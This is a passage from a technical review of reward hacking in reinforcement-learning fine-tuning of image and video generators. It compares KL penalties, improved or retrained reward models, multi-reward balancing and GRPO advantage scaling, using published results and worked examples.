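Liu and colleagues ran each of three training tasks with and without the penalty. They set $\beta$ to 0.04 for GenEval and text rendering and to 0.01 for PickScore. These values are not on the same scale as those in the example, because GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. They measured each task's training reward on held-out prompts for that task, and everything else on DrawBench, a set of varied general prompts. DeQA is a vision-language model that rates distortion and damaged texture, and UnifiedReward is another preference predictor.

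| Training | Training reward | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore on DrawBench | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval, with penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| Text, with penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
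| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
| PickScore, with penalty | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

The model reaches 0.95 on GenEval with or without the penalty, but without it the DeQA score drops from 4.07 to 2.77 and ImageReward falls by half. With the penalty, DeQA drops only to 4.01 and ImageReward rises. The aesthetic score still ends slightly below its original value, so the penalty prevents most of the damage but not all of it. The text task shows the same pattern, but milder.

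When the model is trained on PickScore instead, image quality holds up without the penalty. Liu and colleagues suggest this is probably because PickScore overlaps with the measures they used to check quality. However, the outputs converge on one style, and different seeds give nearly identical pictures. PickScore and the quality measures rate each image separately, so they would not detect this loss of variety. The penalty prevents it in the examples they publish.

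Liu and colleagues report that a KL penalty is not empirically equivalent to stopping an unpenalised run early. Stopping early gives a lower reward, whereas a penalised run eventually reaches the same reward as a full unpenalised run, with better images. The formula for $p^*$ suggests that the penalty does more than slow training, because throughout the run it opposes changes that earn no reward, while early stopping cuts short useful and useless changes together. However, the table compares only one model from each run, and an unpenalised model that had just reached 0.95 might produce better images than one trained for longer at that level.

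*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence from DiffusionNFT, a method that trains the velocity directly and does not need step probabilities. Without a penalty, 400 steps of training raised GenEval to 0.94 but lowered HPSv3, a newer version of the Human Preference Score, from 9.70 to 5.66. With $\beta=0.04$, the model needed 1,200 steps to reach 0.90, but its HPSv3 was 10.04. The longer run did far less harm, which is hard to explain if the penalty only slows training. The penalty did little to preserve variety, which still fell by more than a third.

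Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the KL penalty lengthens training and that the model still hacks the reward on certain prompts. Other teams consider the penalty less important. DanceGRPO omits it by default, and GRPO-Guard, which changes the update rule instead, claims to need no heavy KL penalty.

### A fixed penalty can also block improvement

The reference model is usually worse than the model that training is supposed to produce. He and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Flow-GRPO, argue that a fixed penalty therefore hinders successful training. As the model improves, it moves further from the reference, until the penalty dominates the update. If two images earn equal rewards but the reference model makes one of them 100 times less often, a model that perfectly optimises the penalised objective will also make it 100 times less often, even if it is the kind of picture people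 want.

He and colleagues tested this on counting. They trained on prompts for one to nine objects, then asked for ten or eleven, which the original model almost never managed. Every run had 2,000 steps.

| Training | Accuracy on the training task | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, $\beta=0.04$ | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GRPO, $\beta=0.01$ | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
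| GRPO, no penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The stronger penalty clearly limited the model's improvement. The weaker one slowed learning on the training task but barely reduced performance on ten and eleven objects, so it did not stop the model from going beyond what the original could do. Because all runs had the same number of steps, the table provides little evidence for or against Liu and colleagues' claim that a penalised model catches up with more training.

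GARDO changes the penalty in two ways. First, it penalises only images whose reward looks doubtful. It calculates an image's uncertainty as the share of the batch that the image beats on the training reward, minus the average share it beats on two other predictors, the aesthetic score and ImageReward. If the training reward is text accuracy, an image that beats 95% of the batch on that reward but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward has an uncertainty of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, which suggests that its high text score may come from exploiting the reward. At the start, the penalty applies only to the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty. That share grows by a tenth when a batch's average uncertainty exceeds every value from the last 20 rounds, and shrinks by a tenth when the average falls below all of them.

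Second, GARDO replaces the reference model with a copy of the current one after 100 steps, or sooner if the divergence exceeds a threshold. Third, to counter loss of variety, it gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

The table below gives the GenEval results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps. Variety is the average difference between images for the same prompt, measured with the image-recognition network DINOv3. The run with a fixed penalty also omitted division by the group's standard deviation.

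| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, fixed penalty, $\beta=0.01$ | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety component | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learns about as fast as unpenalised GRPO and avoids most of the harm. On the text task, it reaches 0.92 in 600 steps, compared with 0.93 for unpenalised GRPO and 0.86 with the fixed penalty. But on GenEval, the fixed penalty gives better PickScore and HPSv3 values than GARDO, which scores slightly below the original model on both. GARDO's advantage is therefore speed more than quality. Comparing the methods at equal GenEval scores would show whether any difference in quality remains. The aesthetic and ImageReward predictors can't be used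 for this comparison, because GARDO uses both to choose which images to penalise.

He and colleagues also tried putting those two predictors directly into the reward, with a weight of 0.1 each and 0.8 for text accuracy. The model then learned to render text much more slowly. GARDO uses the extra predictors without training the generator to maximise them, but it works only when their scores reflect the flaw that the training reward misses. Regularly replacing the reference model is also risky because it limits how fast the model drifts but no longer limits the total distance. He and colleagues report no human evaluation, so the evidence for GARDO comes entirely from automatic scores.

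### Why a small divergence may mean little

*Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues nearly the opposite, that the usual penalty gives too little protection. Flow-GRPO compares the trained model's predictions with the reference model's on noisy images that the trained model has produced. As training makes these images unlike any the reference model learned from, the reference model's predictions become unreliable, so agreement with them does not show that an image is normal. Small differences at each denoising step can also add up to a large shift by the last step.

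Ye and colleagues trained a video generator with $\beta=0.1$, ten times the value they later chose for their main runs. The measured divergence levelled off midway through training, but the later videos still developed unrealistic noise textures.

Their alternative, data-regularised diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL), uses the forward KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}}\|p_\theta)$, which averages over the reference model's images. Flow-GRPO uses the reverse divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\|p_{\text{ref}})$, which averages over the trained model's images. Suppose the reference model draws red and blue mugs equally often, plus an occasional blurred mixture of the two. One trained model draws almost only blue mugs, while another draws both colours but too many blurred mixtures.

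| | Red | Blue | Blurred | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Model that keeps one colour | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Model that keeps both | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.31 |

The reverse divergence is smaller for the model that has nearly lost red mugs, because it is weighted towards what that model still draws. The forward divergence penalises the loss of red mugs heavily and the blurs only lightly. *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets* (2022) describes the same tendency in control problems, where a policy trained with forward KL covers the whole range of recorded behaviour.

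In theory, then, reverse KL should be better than forward KL at suppressing strange images, but it can do so in the mug example only because the reference's probability for a blur is known to be 0.01. A real reference model may give unfamiliar images far too much probability, and then the penalty largely disappears. Forward KL doesn't require scoring strange images. It suppresses them only indirectly, by penalising the model for giving ordinary images too little probability. *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024) also found that forward KL worked better than reverse KL in simulated control tasks.

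For a diffusion model, the forward divergence becomes the ordinary pre-training loss. DDRL computes this loss on real videos, so it doesn't need to keep a reference model in memory. It also holds the model near those videos instead of near the original model, and the videos may be better than anything the original model produces.

Simply swapping one divergence for the other would change the ideal solution, however. Maximising $\mathbb E_{p}[R/\beta]-D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\|p)$ gives $p=p_{\text{data}}/(\mu-R/\beta)$, where the constant $\mu$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To recover the exponential form, Ye and colleagues replace $R/\beta$ with $-e^{-(R-Z)/\beta}$, where $Z$ is now a kind of average reward. The condition for the optimum becomes

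$$-e^{-(R-Z)/\beta}+\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{p}=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=p_{\text{data}}\,e^{(R-Z)/\beta}$$

which is the earlier solution with real data in place of the reference model. In their experiments, they dropped this transformation and used ordinary GRPO advantages, so the proof does not strictly cover the algorithm they ran.

### DDRL's human evaluation

Ye and colleagues trained NVIDIA's Cosmos2.5 video generator in two sizes, with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters. The work took about a million GPU hours, over 15% of which went to tuning the competing methods. They used two rewards. VideoAlign averages scores for visual quality, motion and agreement with the prompt, and the other reward averages five VBench measures, including smooth motion and a consistent background. After 256 rounds of training, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO both produced worse videos than the original model,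 and Flow-GRPO did so at every $\beta$ tried from 0.001 to 0.1. The main comparison therefore stops at 128 rounds.

Fifteen people, about half of whom had co-written the paper, cast roughly 9,600 votes on pairs of videos without knowing which method had made each one. The table gives DDRL's lead, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

| Model and reward | Starting from | Lead over original model | Lead over DanceGRPO | Lead over Flow-GRPO |
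|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, VideoAlign | text | 22.9 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| 2B, VideoAlign | image and text | 4.2 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| 2B, VBench | text | 8.9 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| 2B, VBench | image and text | 15.7 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| 14B, VideoAlign | text | 8.4 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 14B, VideoAlign | image and text | 12.5 | 5.9 | 11.6 |
| 14B, VBench | text | 4.5 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| 14B, VBench | image and text | 4.5 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

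DDRL leads in all 24 comparisons. If the votes were spread evenly, each comparison had at most about 400, and the standard error of a lead could be as high as five points. Many of the individual leads are therefore uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to have put DDRL ahead in all 24. A bigger concern is that some voters may have recognised their own method's style.

When the smaller model generated videos from text, training on VideoAlign with DanceGRPO raised its average reward from 0.408 to 0.715, compared with 0.604 for DDRL. But DanceGRPO lowered the score for agreement with the prompt from 1.69 to 1.50, while DDRL improved all three components of the reward. Flow-GRPO left the average unchanged. Ye and colleagues interpret DanceGRPO's results as reward hacking, because one quality improved at the expense of another.

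The votes fit that reading less well. In five of the eight settings, DDRL's lead over the original model is larger than its lead over either competitor. This indirectly suggests that after 128 rounds the competing methods had often improved the videos, but by less than DDRL. The severe failures came with longer training. DDRL could continue to 256 rounds without voters liking its videos less, and its reward rose slightly, to 0.627. As a rough warning sign, Ye and colleagues report that most of a model's outputs show reward hacking when its ordinary pre-training loss has risen by more than 10%.

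In a smaller experiment, they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text, using pictures from the original model in place of real data. The anchor was therefore the starting point, as in Flow-GRPO, but they measured the divergence in the forward direction. They compared models chosen for similar text accuracy: 0.823 for DDRL, 0.845 for Flow-GRPO and 0.846 for DanceGRPO. Voters preferred DDRL to Flow-GRPO by 22.1 points and to DanceGRPO, which had no KL penalty, by 53.0. ImageReward stayed at about its original level of 1.13 with DDRL but fell to 1.03 with Flow-GRPO and 0.80 with DanceGRPO. Flow-GRPO's KL penalty appears to have prevented some of the damage, and the forward version more of it, though with text accuracy about two points lower.

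## The view that the reward model is the weak point

A KL penalty limits the damage a bad score can do, but it doesn't correct the score. Researchers who blame the reward model argue that once optimisation is strong enough, the score determines what the images look like, whatever the update rule.

The formula for the ideal penalised model makes this argument precise. Split the proxy reward into true quality and error, $\tilde r=r^\star+e$, and the formula becomes

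$$p^*(x)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r^\star(x)/\beta}\,e^{e(x)/\beta}$$

Scoring an image half a point too high raises its probability exactly as much as a real half-point improvement in quality. Suppose one image in 1,000 has a striped texture that adds half a point to its score without making the image better. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of stripes rise by a factor of $e^5\approx148$, and 13% of images have them. With $\beta=0.05$, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, and 96% of images have them.

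A flaw can also spread when the score neither rewards nor penalises it. If the score rewards bright colours and malformed hands don't lower it, training favours a change that brightens the colours even if it also spoils the hands. Wang and colleagues point out that the problem is worse because the generator keeps changing during training while the reward model usually stays fixed, so the generator can exploit a weakness in the reward model for as long as training lasts.

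However, the formula describes the end point of ideal training. A real run stops earlier, and a bad update rule could damage images in ways that don't raise any reward. Blaming the reward model therefore requires evidence that different rewards cause different damage.

### One generator, four rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such evidence at the University of California, Los Angeles. They trained the image generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps under each of four reward settings:

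- HPS, the human preference predictor
- Grounding DINO, an object detector used to check whether the image contains what the prompt asked for
- a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether image and prompt match
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Janus-Pro produces an image one discrete token at a time, much as a language model produces text. It uses neither denoising steps nor added sampling noise, so the experiment can test whether the failures need either of them. Because Janus-Pro is not a diffusion or flow-matching model, the experiment can't show how these rewards would affect a flow-matching generator.

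Each reward mostly improved the scores most similar to it. With Grounding DINO or the fine-tuned judge as the reward, the training reward rose while HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA fell. Training on HPS raised both HPS and the aesthetic score, but the images matched their prompts less well, and the scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. PickScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any setting.

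Training with HPS produced pictures with vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours. Training with the detector or the fine-tuned judge produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. All four settings produced structural faults, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and in one case a human body merged with a bear's head. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the oversaturated colours and structural faults remained.

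### What the scores overlook

Hong and colleagues then tested whether reward models can detect such faults. They assembled 202 pairs of images, each pair generated from the same prompt, in which people had judged one image clean and the other distorted. A reward model gets one point for rating the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Distorted image higher | Accuracy |
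|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Fine-tuned judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 43% and 57%, so HPS and DeQA did no better than chance. The aesthetic score did slightly worse than chance. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS gave the distorted image 0.290 and the clean one 0.227.

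Grounding DINO and the fine-tuned judge have a different weakness. Each gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs, though when the two scores differed, the clean image scored higher about three times in four. In GRPO, images with equal rewards get equal advantages, so training on tied scores doesn't favour the clean image. Adding Grounding DINO to HPS didn't remove the distortions because neither score reliably detects them.

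ArtifactReward is the researchers' own remedy. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and the reward is

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

where $p_{\text{no}}$ and $p_{\text{yes}}$ are the model's probabilities for the two answers. Its weights stay as they are. Only the wording of the question changes, through an automatic procedure that uses about 200 labelled images. In each round, the procedure collects images that the current wording misjudges, has a language model diagnose the errors and rewrite the question, and keeps the versions that work best. The final wording mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic styles. Hong and colleagues do not say whether the tuning images are separate from the 202 test pairs, so the 80% may be too favourable.

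They added ArtifactReward to each training setting and to T2I-R1, an existing recipe that combines four rewards. The table gives realism scores on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates the images.

| Training reward | 1B model | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
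| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |
| T2I-R1, four rewards | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.593 | 0.645 |

Realism improved in all ten comparisons. The gains were smallest for T2I-R1, whose larger mixture of rewards already produced more realistic images than the rest. With HPS, the aesthetic rating dropped (from 0.61 to 0.55 on the smaller model), and Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour.

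On the smaller model, every reward raised realism above the original model's score, even without ArtifactReward. HPS and Grounding DINO lowered realism only on the larger model. Training on a flawed reward can therefore add visible distortions while the average image still improves, at least according to GPT-4o. Hong and colleagues report no human evaluation of the trained generators, and GPT-4o may miss some of the same flaws as ArtifactReward, since both are vision-language models judging realism.

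ArtifactReward was also never optimised alone, and the other reward in each run reduced the optimisation pressure on it. It still scored the distorted image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and a long run that maximised it alone would show whether the generator can exploit those errors.

### The same symptoms in flow-matching generators

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, asked people to compare images from Stable Diffusion 3, a flow-matching generator, before and after Flow-GRPO training. Training on PickScore lowered ratings of image quality, and training on text accuracy lowered ratings of both quality and aesthetics.

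Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, sampling in four denoising steps. They used the reward models' gradients, as ReFL does, rather than GRPO. They found that each reward model caused its own pattern of damage, which stayed much the same when they changed how they combined or weighted the rewards.

The table sets these results beside those from Janus-Pro and from earlier GRPO experiments.

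| Training reward | Generator | Training method | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | Janus-Pro | Reinforcement learning on tokens | Oversaturated colour, weaker match to the prompt |
| HPS | FLUX.1-dev | DanceGRPO | Oily look, lower GenEval score |
| HPS | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | Reward gradients | Oversaturation, distorted sharpness, vertical stripes |
| CLIP | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | Reward gradients | Pixelated textures, lost detail |
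| PickScore | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Flow-GRPO without penalty | One style, nearly identical images |
| PickScore | Stable Diffusion 3 | Flow-GRPO | Lower rated quality |
| Object detector | Janus-Pro | Reinforcement learning on tokens | Bare scenes centred on objects |
| Object detector (GenEval) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Flow-GRPO without penalty | DeQA falls from 4.07 to 2.77 |
| Text accuracy | Stable Diffusion 3 | Flow-GRPO | Worse aesthetics and quality |

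HPS led to oversaturated colour in both Janus-Pro and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, although the two generators and their training methods have little in common. This is good evidence that HPS is the cause. The cause of the distorted limbs and duplicated objects is harder to identify. They appeared in Janus-Pro under every reward, which could happen if all the reward models missed these faults or if training itself caused them. ArtifactReward's success doesn't show which explanation is right, because penalising a fault can reduce it whatever its cause.

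### Larger judges

If flawed scores are the problem, a more capable reward model should help. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, tested this at ByteDance with vision-language judges of 1 to 26 billion parameters. Each judge sees two images for the same prompt, along with written criteria, and the reward is its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether one is better than the other. The comparison image is one of the best that the generator made for that prompt before reinforcement learning. (Pref-GRPO also compares images in pairs, but mainly to stop trivial score differences from becoming large updates.)

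Wu and colleagues trained two generators with ReFL and had people check whether the images contained the key elements of their prompts. The accuracy column shows how often each judge agreed with human choices on public data it was not trained on.

| Judge | Accuracy on outside data | FLUX.1-dev, prompt match | Seedream 3.0, prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1B | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
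| 2B | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4B | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8B | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26B | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Larger judges improved results, especially with Seedream, and Wu and colleagues report the same trend for video. The judge's size mattered more than the form of the question. With an 8B judge, switching from a conventional numerical score to the pairwise question raised Seedream's result only from 80.7 to 81.6. Training the judge on written explanations of its choices raised the result further, to 83.6.

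The paper's stronger claim is that large judges resist reward hacking. Its evidence is that, late in training, rewards still varied widely with the 26B judge but had converged on a narrow range with the 1B and 2B judges. Wu and colleagues interpret low variance as a sign that the generator has collapsed into uniform, high-scoring images.

But reward variance depends on the judge as well as on the images. If a small judge gives nearly every decent image a "yes" probability close to 1, its rewards will hardly vary even when the images do. A large judge that makes finer distinctions will give the same images more varied scores. Wu and colleagues did run extended optimisation against the judges, measuring variance over windows of 1,000 iterations, but they report no independent score at successive points in training. Their human check covers prompt match and not aesthetics, which they leave to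 future work, so it would miss oversaturation or a loss of fine detail.

ReFL may at least be a demanding test of a reward model. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier hypothesis that methods with direct access to a reward model's gradients, such as ReFL, exploit that model more easily than reinforcement learning does. If that is right, a judge that withstands ReFL should also withstand GRPO, though nobody has shown this for the 26B judge.

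### Retraining the reward during the run

Mao and colleagues update the reward model during training so that it doesn't stay fixed while the generator changes. They noticed that existing reward models often give low scores to high-quality images. Their method, Adv-GRPO, therefore compares the generator's output with eight reference images per prompt, made with the stronger generator Qwen-Image. When the average PickScore of the generator's images exceeds that of the reference images, they treat this as a sign of hacking and retrain the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder. The generator still trains with GRPO.

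The retraining minimises

$$-\mathbb E_{x\sim q}[\log R(x)]-\mathbb E_{x\sim p}[\log(1-R(x))]$$

where $q$ is the distribution of reference images and $p$ that of generated ones. For any particular image, the best value of $R$ maximises $q\log R+p\log(1-R)$. Setting the derivative $q/R-p/(1-R)$ to zero gives

$$R(x)=\frac{q(x)}{q(x)+p(x)}$$

Suppose 10% of generated images have stripes but only 1% of the references do. The ideal score for a striped image is then 0.01/0.11, or about 0.09. Training makes stripes rarer, and once they appear in 1% of generated images, the score is 0.5 and there is nothing left to correct. Any trick that is common in the output but rare in the references eventually lowers the reward.

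A rule-based reward such as text accuracy has no weights to retrain, so Mao and colleagues instead add a second reward for similarity to a reference image, measured with CLIP.

Adv-GRPO and Flow-GRPO reached about the same training scores, with PickScores of 22.78 and 22.82 respectively and 91% text accuracy for both. Twelve evaluators compared their images on 100 prompts for each reward, with three judgements per prompt. They preferred Adv-GRPO's image quality in 70% of comparisons after training on PickScore, and its aesthetics in 85% after training for text accuracy. These preferences, despite nearly equal rewards, support the view that PickScore and text accuracy miss much of what people want.

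The original biases remained. Compared with the untrained Stable Diffusion 3, Adv-GRPO still lost some image quality when PickScore was the reward, and slightly lowered aesthetics when text accuracy was the reward. Mao and colleagues then replaced the preference predictor with a small classifier attached to the image-recognition network DINOv2. They trained the classifier to tell generated images from references, both as whole images and in patches. Evaluators preferred the resulting generator to the original on quality, aesthetics and prompt match, with a 72% win rate on aesthetics. But text accuracy rose only from 59% to 69%, far below the 91% from training on text directly.

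The DINO reward measures resemblance to the reference images. When the references were anime pictures, the generator learned to draw anime. Part of the advantage over Flow-GRPO may therefore come from the Qwen-Image reference pictures, which Flow-GRPO never received. Mao and colleagues controlled for this by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3 directly on the references. Evaluators still preferred the DINO-trained model in over 70% of comparisons on quality and aesthetics, so the adversarial training added to the gain from the references.

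Mao and colleagues also report that Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty reached only 80% text accuracy and a PickScore of 21.84. The Flow-GRPO paper reports 92% and 23.31 for a related model trained with the penalty. The penalty in the Adv-GRPO comparison was probably badly tuned or the run was too short, so this result is weak evidence on whether retraining the reward works better than a good penalty.

Adv-GRPO's reward faces optimisation pressure throughout training, which makes it a better test than ArtifactReward. But the PickScore runs lasted only about 1,000 iterations. According to an appendix, generated images also outscored the references throughout training. That is a warning sign by the method's own rule, although it is unclear from the appendix whether the scores came from the retrained or the original reward models. *AdvDMD* (2026) extends the idea to few-step generators, using a continuously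 trained classifier that examines partly noisy images as well as finished ones.

### Balancing several rewards

Combining existing rewards is easier than building a new one, and one score may catch what another misses. On FLUX, training with HPS alone lowered the GenEval score, and adding CLIP restored it. But in a weighted sum, the simplest combination, a large gain on one reward can outweigh a loss on another. When Mao and colleagues trained on PickScore and text accuracy together, text accuracy reached 91%, but PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below the original model's 21.70.

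Ba and colleagues attribute reward hacking to differences between prompts in how high a good image can score. They write the usual objective as minimising $C-\sum_k w_kR_k$, where the constant $C$ is the target for every prompt, and argue that a target above what good images can reach pushes the generator into hacking. This can't be quite right as stated, because the gradient of that expression doesn't depend on $C$, so changing the target would not change training. The objective lacks a point at which to stop, and so does GRPO, because some images always score above their group's average.

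Their method does supply a stopping point. Before training, they generate 50 images per prompt and score each with four reward models. They keep the Pareto front, the images for which any image that scores higher on one reward scores lower on another. If three images score (0.9, 0.7), (0.8, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.7) on two rewards, the first two form the front. Training then pulls the scores of worse images towards the front. They use optimal transport to match each worse image to a front image, making the total squared distance between matched scores as small as possible.

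The second part of the method removes reward models that damage the images. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o compares the current images with examples of the damage each reward model typically causes. If it detects damage, training returns to an earlier checkpoint and continues without the reward model that GPT-4o identifies as the cause. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases. In the main run, it removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600. That left ICT, which scores how well an image matches its prompt, and HP, which predicts human preference. From step 800, training used these two and replaced the fixed front with the best images from the current generator.

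| Training | Better than the original on all four rewards | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|
| HPS only | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| HP only | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Best weighted sum of four | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Fixed front, no removals | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Fixed front, with removals | 14.9% | 4.3% |
| Full method | 17.1% | 2.4% |

Removing the troublesome reward models and returning to earlier checkpoints together doubled the share of images that improved on every measure. PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, which training did not use, also rose slightly. In a study with ten annotators and 300 prompts, the full method won 76% of comparisons against the original model and 80% against the weighted sum. It won only 61% against training on HP alone, so one good preference model provided much of the benefit.

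Ba and colleagues attribute the removals to low accuracy, calling CLIP and HPS weak rewards that are easy to exploit. On two sets of human choices, CLIP predicted the preferred image 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and ICT and HP about 88%. Ba and some of the same colleagues had earlier developed ICT, HP and one of the two test sets, which may favour those models. The order of removal doesn't fit this explanation well, because HPS failed 400 steps before the less accurate CLIP.

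It is also unclear whether HPS caused the first failure. For one prompt that Ba and colleagues followed through a run, experts blamed HPS for damage from step 200 onwards. If training had been exploiting HPS, the HPS score should have risen, but it fell from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.224 at step 500, while the ICT score rose from 0.78 to 0.87.

The accurate reward models are not safe under stronger optimisation either. Ba and colleagues collected examples of damage from all four reward models to teach GPT-4o what to look for. Optimising for HP produced artifacts along edges and oversaturated colour transitions. Optimising for ICT caused the mildest damage of the four, producing overly smooth pictures without depth.

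## The view that group scaling turns trivial score differences into large updates

Even an accurate reward model gives slightly different scores to two equally good images. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces reward hacking to the way GRPO scales these differences. When a group's scores lie close together, their standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns negligible gaps into full-sized advantages, which the paper calls illusory.

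Suppose HPS scores four images for each of two prompts:

| | Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0.281, 0.282, 0.283, 0.284 | 0.0011 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| Second prompt | 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.056 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |

The gaps are 50 times as large for the second prompt, but the advantages are identical. The spread for the first prompt may be only noise in the reward model. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same example with CLIP scores. It also derives a formula in which the division biases the estimated advantage, inflating it most where scores vary least.

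The squares of a group's advantages always average 1, so a group with tightly clustered scores gets an update as large as a widely spread group's, but no larger, on much weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues write that the size of the gradient is proportional to one over the standard deviation, which is misleading because the deviations being divided shrink along with it.

### Noise and bias

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes the point about evidence precise by treating each score as true quality plus random noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, it accounts for 80% of the variance in the first group above and 0.03% in the second. The paper found that removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of text when the reward was noisy, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise.

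Random noise alone can't explain oversaturated pictures, though. It favours different images in different groups, so its effects tend to cancel out and mainly slow training. A steady drift requires an error that always favours the same trait. Suppose HPS adds 0.001 to the score of the more saturated of two images. The bonus hardly matters when one image is clearly better, but when the two are equally good it determines which scores higher, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns that tiny difference into a full-sized update every time.

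The scaling argument therefore also needs a biased reward model, and it best explains damage from small biases. Some errors are already large before scaling. In Hong and colleagues' test, HPS scored a distorted picture of a handbag 0.063 higher than a clean one, a gap larger than the standard deviation of the second group above.

When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev using Flow-GRPO with HPS as the reward, the score kept rising while the images collapsed into heavy oversaturation at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images more gradually became unnaturally dark. HPS scores vary less within a group, so its earlier failure fits the theory, but the two reward models differ in many other ways.

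### Win rates instead of scores

Pref-GRPO replaces each image's score with its win rate. A vision-language judge, UnifiedReward-Think, compares every pair of images in the group, and the reward for image $i$ is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb 1(x_i\succ x_j)$$

An image that beats five of the seven others in a group of eight gets a win rate of 5/7, or 0.71. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean win rate and divides by the standard deviation, as before. A group of eight needs 28 comparisons instead of eight scores, which raised scoring time per training step from 3 to 7 seconds in the paper's test. With groups of 16, the time rose from 5 to 22 seconds.

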